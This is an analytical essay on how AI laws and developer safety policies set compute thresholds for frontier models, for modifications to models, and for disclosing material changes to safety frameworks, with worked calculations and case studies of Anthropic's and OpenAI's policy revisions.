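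Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. At either end of those ranges, a threshold ten times lower would cover slightly more than twice as many models.

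Anthropic's disclosure weakens both the count and the forecast. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of most leading models from clues such as hardware and performance. If they have overestimated Claude's compute, they may have placed other models on the wrong side of a threshold too. The forecast is also extrapolated from past growth in training compute, so it will be too high if developers get more of their progress from algorithms.

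The number of models is a poor measure of the burden on small firms, because one large company can release a dozen. The financial tests in Anthropic's proposal would exempt the start-up with the $14 million model. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which has no revenue test.

The claim that 10^25 operations is far below the frontier is true of the largest training runs but less convincing for capabilities. If a model can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, and some Claude models use much less, leading models can fall between the two thresholds. A legislator who wants to cover them has to lower the compute threshold or add a test that doesn't depend on compute.

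### How better algorithms lower the compute needed

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. When it improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations falls to:

10^26 ÷ g^t after t years

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year.

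| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 27 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |

With sixfold gains each year, a developer could match the 10^26 model after one year with a run well below California's threshold, and after two years with a run below the EU's. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. Even at the slower rate, matching what that many operations could achieve then would now take about 4 × 10^24.

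These estimates are averages, and progress on one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, could be faster or slower. The pace may also have changed since researchers collected their data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

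Whether this supports a lower threshold depends on the law's purpose. The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because the same danger takes less compute each year. But it may need to rise as the largest training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models. McCandlish's complaint fits the first purpose and Sacks's fits the second, so both can be right about the same threshold. The phrase "frontier model" suggests the second purpose, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

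One possible correction is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If algorithms are six times as efficient as in a baseline year, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. The adjustment is hard to choose. Over two years, the slower estimate of efficiency gains multiplies compute by 8 and the faster one by 36, so two competent analysts could give figures for the same model that differ more than fourfold. A developer would also have trouble applying the rule in advance, because nobody knows next year's efficiency gain.

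### Compute spent after training

A count of training compute stops when the model's parameters stop changing. A developer or customer can still get better results from the finished model by using more computation on each task (inference compute), which lets the model work through a problem at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy drew attention to this "inference scaling" in 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

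The model from the last section uses 200 billion parameters for each token and took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train before any reinforcement learning. At two operations per parameter for each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations. A customer who lets the model work on one problem for 10 million tokens uses 10,000 times as many operations. The model may then solve problems that it could not solve in a short reply, though its training total is still 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

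Ten thousand copies of this model, each producing 100 tokens a second for a year, would together use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold. None of these operations count towards the threshold unless the developer uses the output to train a model.

If the total included inference, a weak but popular chatbot would eventually cross any threshold, because the compute used after release depends on how many customers the model attracts. Compute per task is a better measure of what a model can do, but customers often choose it, so the developer could not know before release whether the rule applied.

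Under California's November plan, each company developing AI would report every quarter how it divides its computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The reports would cover inference compute, which a total of training compute omits. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies could not avoid the cap by relabelling the work.

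### Ways to update a threshold

LawAI accepted in its comments on the draft California report that any threshold will become obsolete. It still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, and recommended that governments be able to update compute thresholds quickly, regularly and easily. Legislators have given regulators very different powers to do so.

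The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, and it would suit a world in which leading models always need more compute. An Under Secretary who accepted McCandlish's argument could not act on it unless Congress passed another law.

California's legislature kept the power to change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Later amendments removed the attorney general's power. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier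 developer and a large frontier developer.

The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A training compute threshold lets developers tell early, since they budget for compute before they begin. Determining whether they meet it is reasonably simple, apart from the uncertainties in counting reinforcement learning. But training compute is hard for outsiders to verify. According to McCandlish, they had been overestimating Claude's, and they learned this only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Annual revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it reveals little about a model.

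The department must also consult interested parties and follow any definition in federal law, to the extent that it is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its threshold of 10^26, the department would have a reason to keep California's threshold the same. It could still recommend a lower one by arguing that the federal figure no longer covered models at the frontier.

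The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a tracker of reports that agencies owe the legislature, lists due dates up to 2030 but no published report. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, so commenters could not have used the disclosure.

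A recommendation doesn't change the law until the legislature passes a bill. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 by default, although an urgency measure with two-thirds support in both houses could take effect on signature. Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations on 1 January 2027, and the legislature adopts it that year without an urgency measure. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, then by the time the threshold applied, 1.7 × 10^24 operations would achieve what took 10^25 when the department recommended it.

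The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. This is faster than passing a new law, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it still falls by more than half in six months. In the meantime, the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, a power that California's regulators lack.

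A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, would adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. This would answer much of Sacks's objection, because companies well behind the largest runs would no longer be covered.

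A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known training run would also make one company's duties depend on another's training. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a model of 6 × 10^25 would be covered. If a rival then announced a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the developer would no longer be covered, although its model would be no less dangerous. The rule would work only if companies disclosed their largest runs. It would favour efficient developers even more than a fixed threshold does. For example, a Claude model that was the most capable available but used only 4 × 10^25 operations would be below the relative threshold in both cases.

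The federal government's voluntary framework for testing models before release still had no settled definition of a covered frontier model in September 2026, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A source described the working definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making one. That definition will not go out of date as algorithms improve, but it depends on each company to say when it applies.

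## Thresholds for changes to a model

The European Commission's one-third rule is the clearest threshold in AI law for changes to a model. It indicates when a company that alters another company's model becomes legally responsible for the altered model.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model but does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers such a change likely when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but it cites no measurements to support that fraction.

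The model in the worked example took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP before any reinforcement learning, so its threshold is:

4.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train the model on about 13 trillion more tokens, which would cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens of legal documents would use only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.25% of the original training compute. The European Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It expects more modifiers to become providers as companies use more compute for modifications.

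The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, but only 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it uses 3.8 billion. A fixed threshold between those figures would apply only to the company training the larger model, even if both companies used the same amount of data. A fraction avoids this because the number of parameters cancels out.

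The threshold still depends on the amount of original training data. One small model in the European Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so a modifier crosses the threshold after training it on 1.1 trillion more. Another has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, so a modifier can add 12 trillion before crossing the threshold. A company that added 2 trillion tokens would become a provider of the larger model but not of the smaller one.

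If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The substitute can be far stricter than the real threshold:

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate the figure | Threshold if it cannot |
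|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the second case, a modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model could become a provider by using 0.4% of that amount. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the total, or to estimate it from the published size of the model and its training data.

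A modifier that has the figure may still not know whether it is above the threshold. The rule divides one estimate by another, and the Commission's 30% margin of error applies to both. If both are off by the full margin in opposite directions, a modification reported as 25% of the original could be as low as 13% or as high as 46%.

The rule also leaves a small gap around the 10^25 threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification used 22% of the original compute, so neither company would have to notify the Commission if the one-third figure were the only test. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, because the figure is only an indication.

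### What a modifier must do once it becomes a provider

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model must document the modification for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, not the original developer's training of the model. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

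The duties are heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks. The modifier must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

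Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while keeping the parameters on their own servers, so it can be unclear which company modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. A contractor that trains the model on the original developer's behalf is not a downstream modifier.

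### What the original developer reports instead

If the original developer and an outside company each trained the worked example's model with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 42% of the original training compute, only the outside company would have to notify the Commission, because the original developer's later training belongs to the same model's lifecycle.

This difference makes sense if the rule is meant to identify who is responsible for a model, because the original developer already has duties under the Act, while the outside company would have none without the rule. But it means the EU has not set a general numeric threshold for how much a model can change before someone must report it.

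The AI Office sees the original developer's updated documentation only on request. The Act requires continuous assessment of systemic risks, and the Commission suggests combining routine monitoring with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories may develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They explain that judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report, which they must update if a change materially undermines the explanation. Further training, new tools or more inference compute can have this effect. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before putting the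 changed model on the market. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The Code relaxes some of these requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause serious harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of the relevant dangerous capabilities, and must have no known difference in design or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer can skip the six-monthly update and does not need outside evaluators.

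This test and a threshold based on a percentage of compute can give opposite results. If a developer retrains a model on programming problems with 1% of the original compute and its hacking scores rise, the model fails the test. If the developer adds 50% more compute to improve the model's Portuguese, and neither the scores nor the safeguards change, the model can pass. However, the test depends on the quality of the benchmarks, which the developer chooses and runs itself.

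### "Substantially modified" in California and Congress

Under SB 53, each large developer decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. One developer could use a 25% increase in compute as its criterion, while another could use a rise in test scores. Smaller frontier developers must also apply the phrase, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion they use.

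The FRONTIER Act, as the US House of Representatives received it in July 2026, would define the term. A substantial modification is "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives three examples:

- The developer enables a new fine-tuning capability, so that customers can train the model on their own data. They could use this to weaken its refusal of dangerous requests.
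- The developer releases the model's weights (its parameters), so that anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model outside the developer's control.
- The developer adds a new feature. This could be the ability to browse the web or run programs.

These examples closely resemble a list in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published 15 months before the bill. OpenAI also includes updates that produce an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The bill has no such example, so it is unclear how the bill treats further training. A developer that retrains a model and offers it through the same service with the same features has arguably not changed how the model is deployed. Yet the bill's definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are substantial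 modifications too. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write criteria for the term and could settle the question. A developer might also have to report the retrained model simply because it was "new".

A compute percentage would miss all three of the bill's examples, because a developer can make each of these changes without any further training. The table applies both approaches to the worked example:

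| Change | Added training compute | More than a third? | Substantial modification under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can fine-tune the model | None | No | Yes, if it requires a risk assessment |
| The developer releases the weights | None | No | Yes, if it requires a risk assessment |
| The model can run programs | Little or none | No | Yes, if significant and it requires a risk assessment |
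| Training removes the model's refusals | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (1%) | No | Unclear |
| Long additional training run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (42%) | Yes | Unclear |

The fourth row draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Anthropic judged that someone with a model's weights could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. It therefore classified a model as dangerous if improvements within that budget would make it dangerous. A change threshold low enough to catch training on this scale would also apply to much ordinary fine-tuning. In the worked example, 1% of the original compute is enough to train on 400 billion tokens of any kind.

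### The multiples that developers set for themselves

Leading developers once used numeric thresholds to decide when a model needed new safety tests. They measured growth in effective compute rather than raw operations. Crossing a threshold did not require them to notify anyone outside the company, but it identified changes large enough to make earlier tests unreliable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the lowest multiple. The company planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

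Anthropic chose to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and explained how this interval fitted into its safety margin. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the danger level. If a model is just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute will be almost four times that level at the next. Anthropic can then pause training with a factor of about 1.5 to spare. A sixfold interval between tests would leave almost no margin.

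Anthropic also committed to testing every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a large increase in effective compute. It expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

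Better algorithms alone could trigger these tests. If a developer trained each new model with the same number of operations but its methods became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would double in about five months, quadruple in about nine months and grow sixfold in a year. Raw training compute would stay the same, so a threshold based on it would not be triggered.

The weakness was in how effective compute would be measured. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. It proposed to track this through capabilities, for example by measuring loss on a test set. On that measure, OpenAI's o1 would have shown almost no growth over GPT-4o, despite its much higher capability score.

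### What happened to the numbers

OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025. Its new framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, significant changes in deployment, and updates that make an existing model unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI did not list the removal among its key changes. It came closest to explaining it when it said that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. If so, growth in compute had become a less useful warning of new capabilities.

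Anthropic kept its fourfold multiple for longer. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which METR quotes, required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one given such an assessment. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It used calendar time for those improvements because it had no more precise metric for their effect.

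By July 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer included the fourfold trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic says more generally that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment.

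Google DeepMind also replaced its number with a general standard. Version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, requires a new risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". DeepMind reasons that such a change may undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. This is similar to the Code of Practice's reason for updating a Model Report. The South Korean company Naver still used a numeric trigger in the framework METR reviewed in December 2025. Naver aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, with compute as one indicator.

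| Developer | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute (2023) | Every frontier model released, and significant changes to existing ones (2025) |
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute or three months (2023) | A "significantly more capable" model, plus reports every three to six months (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (2025) |

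These revisions count against putting a fixed multiple of effective compute into law. The companies had better data on their own models than any regulator, and three of them still abandoned the multiple within three years. But abandoning it also gave them more discretion. An employee could have checked whether the company had let effective compute grow fourfold without running a test, whereas whether a model is "significantly more capable" is a matter of judgement. Outsiders could check neither, since the companies did not have to publish their effective compute.

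### Why the baseline matters

Suppose the developer in the worked example releases five new versions of its model, each with 25% more cumulative training compute than the one before:

1.25^5 ≈ 3.05

The fifth version has used just over three times the compute of the original. The table measures each version against two possible baselines for a one-third threshold:

| Version | Cumulative training compute | Increase from the previous version | Increase from the original |
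|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 × 10^25 | None | None |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 25% | 144% |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 25% | 205% |

If the rule compares each version with the previous one, the developer never has to report, even though the fourth version passes California's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. If the rule always compares versions with the original, the developer must report the second version and every later one, however small the change. A sixth version with only 0.1% more compute than the fifth must be reported because it is still far above the original.

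A baseline that moves with each report avoids both problems. The developer reports version 2, which becomes the new baseline. Version 3 is only 25% above it, but version 4 is 56% above it and requires another report. Anthropic's May 2025 policy used a moving baseline, comparing each model with the last one to undergo a full assessment.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a newly released model triggers a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. Anthropic could therefore release a model with fewer safeguards without triggering that clause if it had already analysed a more powerful one. The weaker model would still appear in the next regular risk report, up to six months later.

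The European Commission measures modifications against "the original model", but its guidelines do not explain what this means when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose five companies make the five versions in the table, each starting from its predecessor's work. If the original is the model that each company received, every modification uses 25% of the original's compute, and no company becomes a provider under the one-third criterion. If the original is the first model in the chain, the third company becomes a provider, because the compute it adds is 39% of the first model's. A rule that added all the modifications together would make the second company a provider, because its version took 56% more compute than the first model.

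## Changes to published safety frameworks

A developer can change how it treats all its models by rewriting its safety framework, without training anything. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with the US FRONTIER Act, require developers to disclose "material" changes to their frameworks, but none sets a numeric threshold for what counts as material. The EU's Code of Practice requires disclosure of every update, however small.

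### The duty in each text

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification on its website within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The framework must include any criteria that trigger updates, but readers can learn from those only when the company will revise the document, not which revisions it will treat as material.

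A developer should eventually publish even immaterial changes on its website, because the law requires it to publish the framework it follows. It must justify a change and meet the 30-day deadline only if the change is material. California excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the section has no similar exception for a developer that misses the deadline because it honestly misjudged a change as immaterial.

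A framework is binding, so a developer that has promised six weeks of testing and no longer wants to do it can either break the promise and risk a fine, or amend the framework and explain why. The law puts few limits on amendments, provided that the framework still covers the required topics.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", so there is more text for a developer to modify later. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office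 could probably use its rulemaking power to define "material", including with numeric thresholds.

New York's statute sets a numeric threshold for ownership disclosure, requiring a privately held large developer to file a statement naming everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Shares are easy to count, but the statute provides no comparable unit for measuring a change of policy.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, contains the same 30-day rule but gives developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework. From that date, it also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on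 frameworks, including the 30-day rule, so it could disagree with a developer about whether a past change was material.

The FRONTIER Act, as the US House of Representatives received it in July, is the only one of the four American texts that defines "material modification". It defines the term as "a significant change" to the framework, including a significant change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk under it. "Significant" is no more precise than "material", but the part about managing risk may reach further than state law, because it could cover changes in what the company does as well as in what the document says. The developer would have 30 days from the date of the modification to publish a justification. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a justification ten days late could cost the developer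 $10 million.

The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them at least every six months. Within 30 days of receiving each assessment, the developer would send the Under Secretary of Commerce a report that includes a copy of its framework. The bill would not require developers to send the Under Secretary each change to their frameworks as it happens.

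The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code on systemic risk, instead requires every framework update to come with a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. The chapter also uses the word "materially", but in setting out when a company must reassess its framework. For example, a company must do so if its safeguards have become materially less effective, and otherwise every 12 months.

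| Text | Changes covered | What the developer provides | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Material" | New framework and justification | The public | 30 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | "Material" | New framework and justification | The public | 30 days |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2028) | "Material" | New framework and justification | The public | 30 days |
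| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Material", meaning "significant" | Justification | The public | 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Every update | Unredacted framework with changelog | AI Office | Five business days |

Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories and note that Meta declined to sign. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has warned that it may ask them for more information, including about changes to their models.

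### Notice after the change

All five texts let a developer change its framework before disclosing the change. This matters most when the developer releases a model between the change and the disclosure.

Suppose a developer has signed the EU Code and also counts as a large developer under California law. On Tuesday 1 June 2027, it confirms a new framework that cuts testing before release from six weeks to two, and on 14 June it releases a model after two weeks of testing. The AI Office must have access to the new framework by 8 June, six days before the release. The public in California may have to wait until 1 July, 17 days after the release.

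During those 17 days, the company's website could show both a transparency report for the new model and a framework that still promises six weeks of testing. Because the company doesn't have to disclose how long the tests took, a reader would reasonably assume six weeks. It would be false for the company to state this, but it is less clear whether leaving the old framework online for the permitted 30 days also counts as a false statement.

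California doesn't specify when a modification happens, which could be when executives approve it, when staff begin to follow it, or on the effective date printed on the cover. The EU Code avoids this problem by counting its five business days from when an update is "confirmed" and requiring each framework to explain how the company determines that.

The EU comes closest to advance notice with a company's first framework. The company must confirm this framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, so the AI Office should have it about a week before release. The AI Office learns of a later update before a release only if the company leaves enough time between the update and the release.

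Advance notice would let a regulator question a weaker safeguard before a model depends on it. It would also delay improvements, and a company that finds a flaw in its filters should be able to tighten its rules the next day. Legislators could require advance notice only for changes that weaken a framework, but many revisions tighten some rules and loosen others, and the company would be the first to judge the overall effect.

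### Counting a change of text

The FRONTIER Act would leave it to the Under Secretary to set criteria for when a change is "material" and when a change to a model is "substantial". The criteria would be due within 180 days of enactment, after the public had a chance to comment on a draft. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the criteria would be due by 28 August 2027 and the first frameworks by 1 March 2028. Developers would therefore know what counts as a material change before they wrote the frameworks the rule would apply to.

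The bill doesn't say whether the criteria should be numeric. An official who wanted numeric criteria could count at least three things: changed words, changed commitments, and changed numbers.

Imagine a framework of 12,000 words that contains 80 commitments and 15 numbers, such as testing periods and score thresholds. The table shows five possible edits to it:

| Edit | Words changed | Commitments changed | Numbers changed | Effect |
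|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company rewrites its introduction | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| "We will pause" becomes "we may pause" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Pausing is optional |
| Full risk assessments take place every six months, not every three | 1 | 1 | 1 | Half as many assessments |
| A model counts as dangerous at a test score of 80%, not 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fewer models need extra safeguards |
| The company deletes a promise to filter questions about pathogens | 15 | 1 | 0 | One safeguard disappears |

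A rule that treated a change of more than 5% of the words as material would have a threshold of 600 words. It would cover the new introduction, which has no effect on safety, but not the other four edits, which together change 18 words, or 0.15% of the document. A threshold low enough to cover those edits would also cover spelling corrections.

Counting commitments works better, since each of the four harmful edits changes a commitment and the new introduction changes none. But a percentage is still the wrong test, because four commitments out of 80 is exactly 5%, and a company could make all four changes at once without exceeding a 5% threshold. The rule would have to require disclosure whenever the company removes or weakens any commitment.

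A threshold based on counting commitments would require someone to decide what a commitment is. "We will test every model before release and publish the results" could be one commitment or two. "We aim to involve outside experts" might be a commitment or just a hope. A company and an auditor could reach different totals for the same document, and a company that expected an unfavourable count could merge several promises into one sentence. Counting would also give equal weight to a promise to stop training a dangerous model and a promise to update a contact address.

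Counting changed numbers is the most reliable method, but in this example it catches only two of the four harmful edits. The Under Secretary could combine methods by listing kinds of change that are always material, such as a higher risk threshold, a longer interval between tests, the removal of a safeguard, or a change from "will" to "may". The list would not need a percentage, but someone would still have to notice when a company removes a safeguard and calls the change a reorganisation.

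### Why one word can outweigh a chapter

A word count can miss important changes to a safety framework, because an edit of one or two words can remove an obligation. For example, changing "will" to "may" in "We will pause training if we cannot secure the model" makes the pause optional. Adding "where practicable" has much the same effect, since the company decides what is practicable.

Changing a definition can have even wider effects. Suppose a framework requires safety tests before "deployment" and uses that word in 40 places. If the company changes the definition from "any use outside the research team" to "release to the public", it no longer has to test a model before staff outside the research team use it. The edit changes the meaning of all 40 passages, but a comparison of the two versions would show only one edited sentence. California requires a framework to cover decisions to use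 a model extensively inside the company, so the edited framework might also violate the law.

A long chapter of a safety framework may contain no instructions. Companies use their frameworks to describe their view of AI, explain why they chose certain tests and discuss research they hope to do. They can rewrite all of that without changing what any employee has to do.

Software can quickly list every difference between two versions of a document, but tracing what depends on the edited words is harder. The changelog the EU requires may therefore be more useful than any count of changes, because the company knows why it made each edit and has to explain it. A weakness of the changelog is that the company also chooses how to describe its edits.

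### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required, and it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 kept these elements. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

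Anthropic released the new policy on its stated effective date and published an announcement discussing its reasons the same day (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 allows 30 days to publish both the text and the justification.

However, SB 53 may not have required either. Anthropic called the policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement, and had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet SB 53. California's 30-day rule applies to the framework a company maintains under the law. A company that keeps its legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious promises in another can withdraw the promises without triggering the rule, whether the rule's threshold is qualitative or numeric.

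A count of the words changed would have flagged version 3.0. Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports and governance, and the safety levels at the centre of the first version now appear in an appendix of notes. But the count would have been just as high if Anthropic had reorganised the document and kept the pause, and close to zero if it had only deleted the pause from version 2.2.

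A count of commitments would have detected the deletion in both cases, provided that the person counting recognised it. A count of numbers would have missed it, because the promise depended on whether protections were adequate, not on any figure. That count would have detected the removal of the fourfold trigger for full assessments, which had disappeared by July 2026. An official alerted to the missing trigger would have had a reason to read the rest of the document, but the alert would have been about the less important change.

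### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, before any of these disclosure rules applied, and published a list of the main changes with the new text. The beta had rated models at four levels of risk, from low to critical, and the new version kept only "High" and "Critical". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

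OpenAI also added a clause under which it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause makes other requirements in the framework depend partly on what competitors do.

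A rule covering only deleted or weakened commitments could miss this clause, since OpenAI could have added it without altering any existing sentence. A word count would have included it, but only as a small part of a much larger rewrite. To cover it reliably, a rule would have to count any new exception as a change to every commitment the exception could affect.

OpenAI's list of main changes didn't mention that the twofold trigger for new tests was gone. Comparing the numbers in the two versions would have shown this immediately. If OpenAI had been required to justify each number it removed, it would also have had to explain why.

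### Anthropic's smaller revisions

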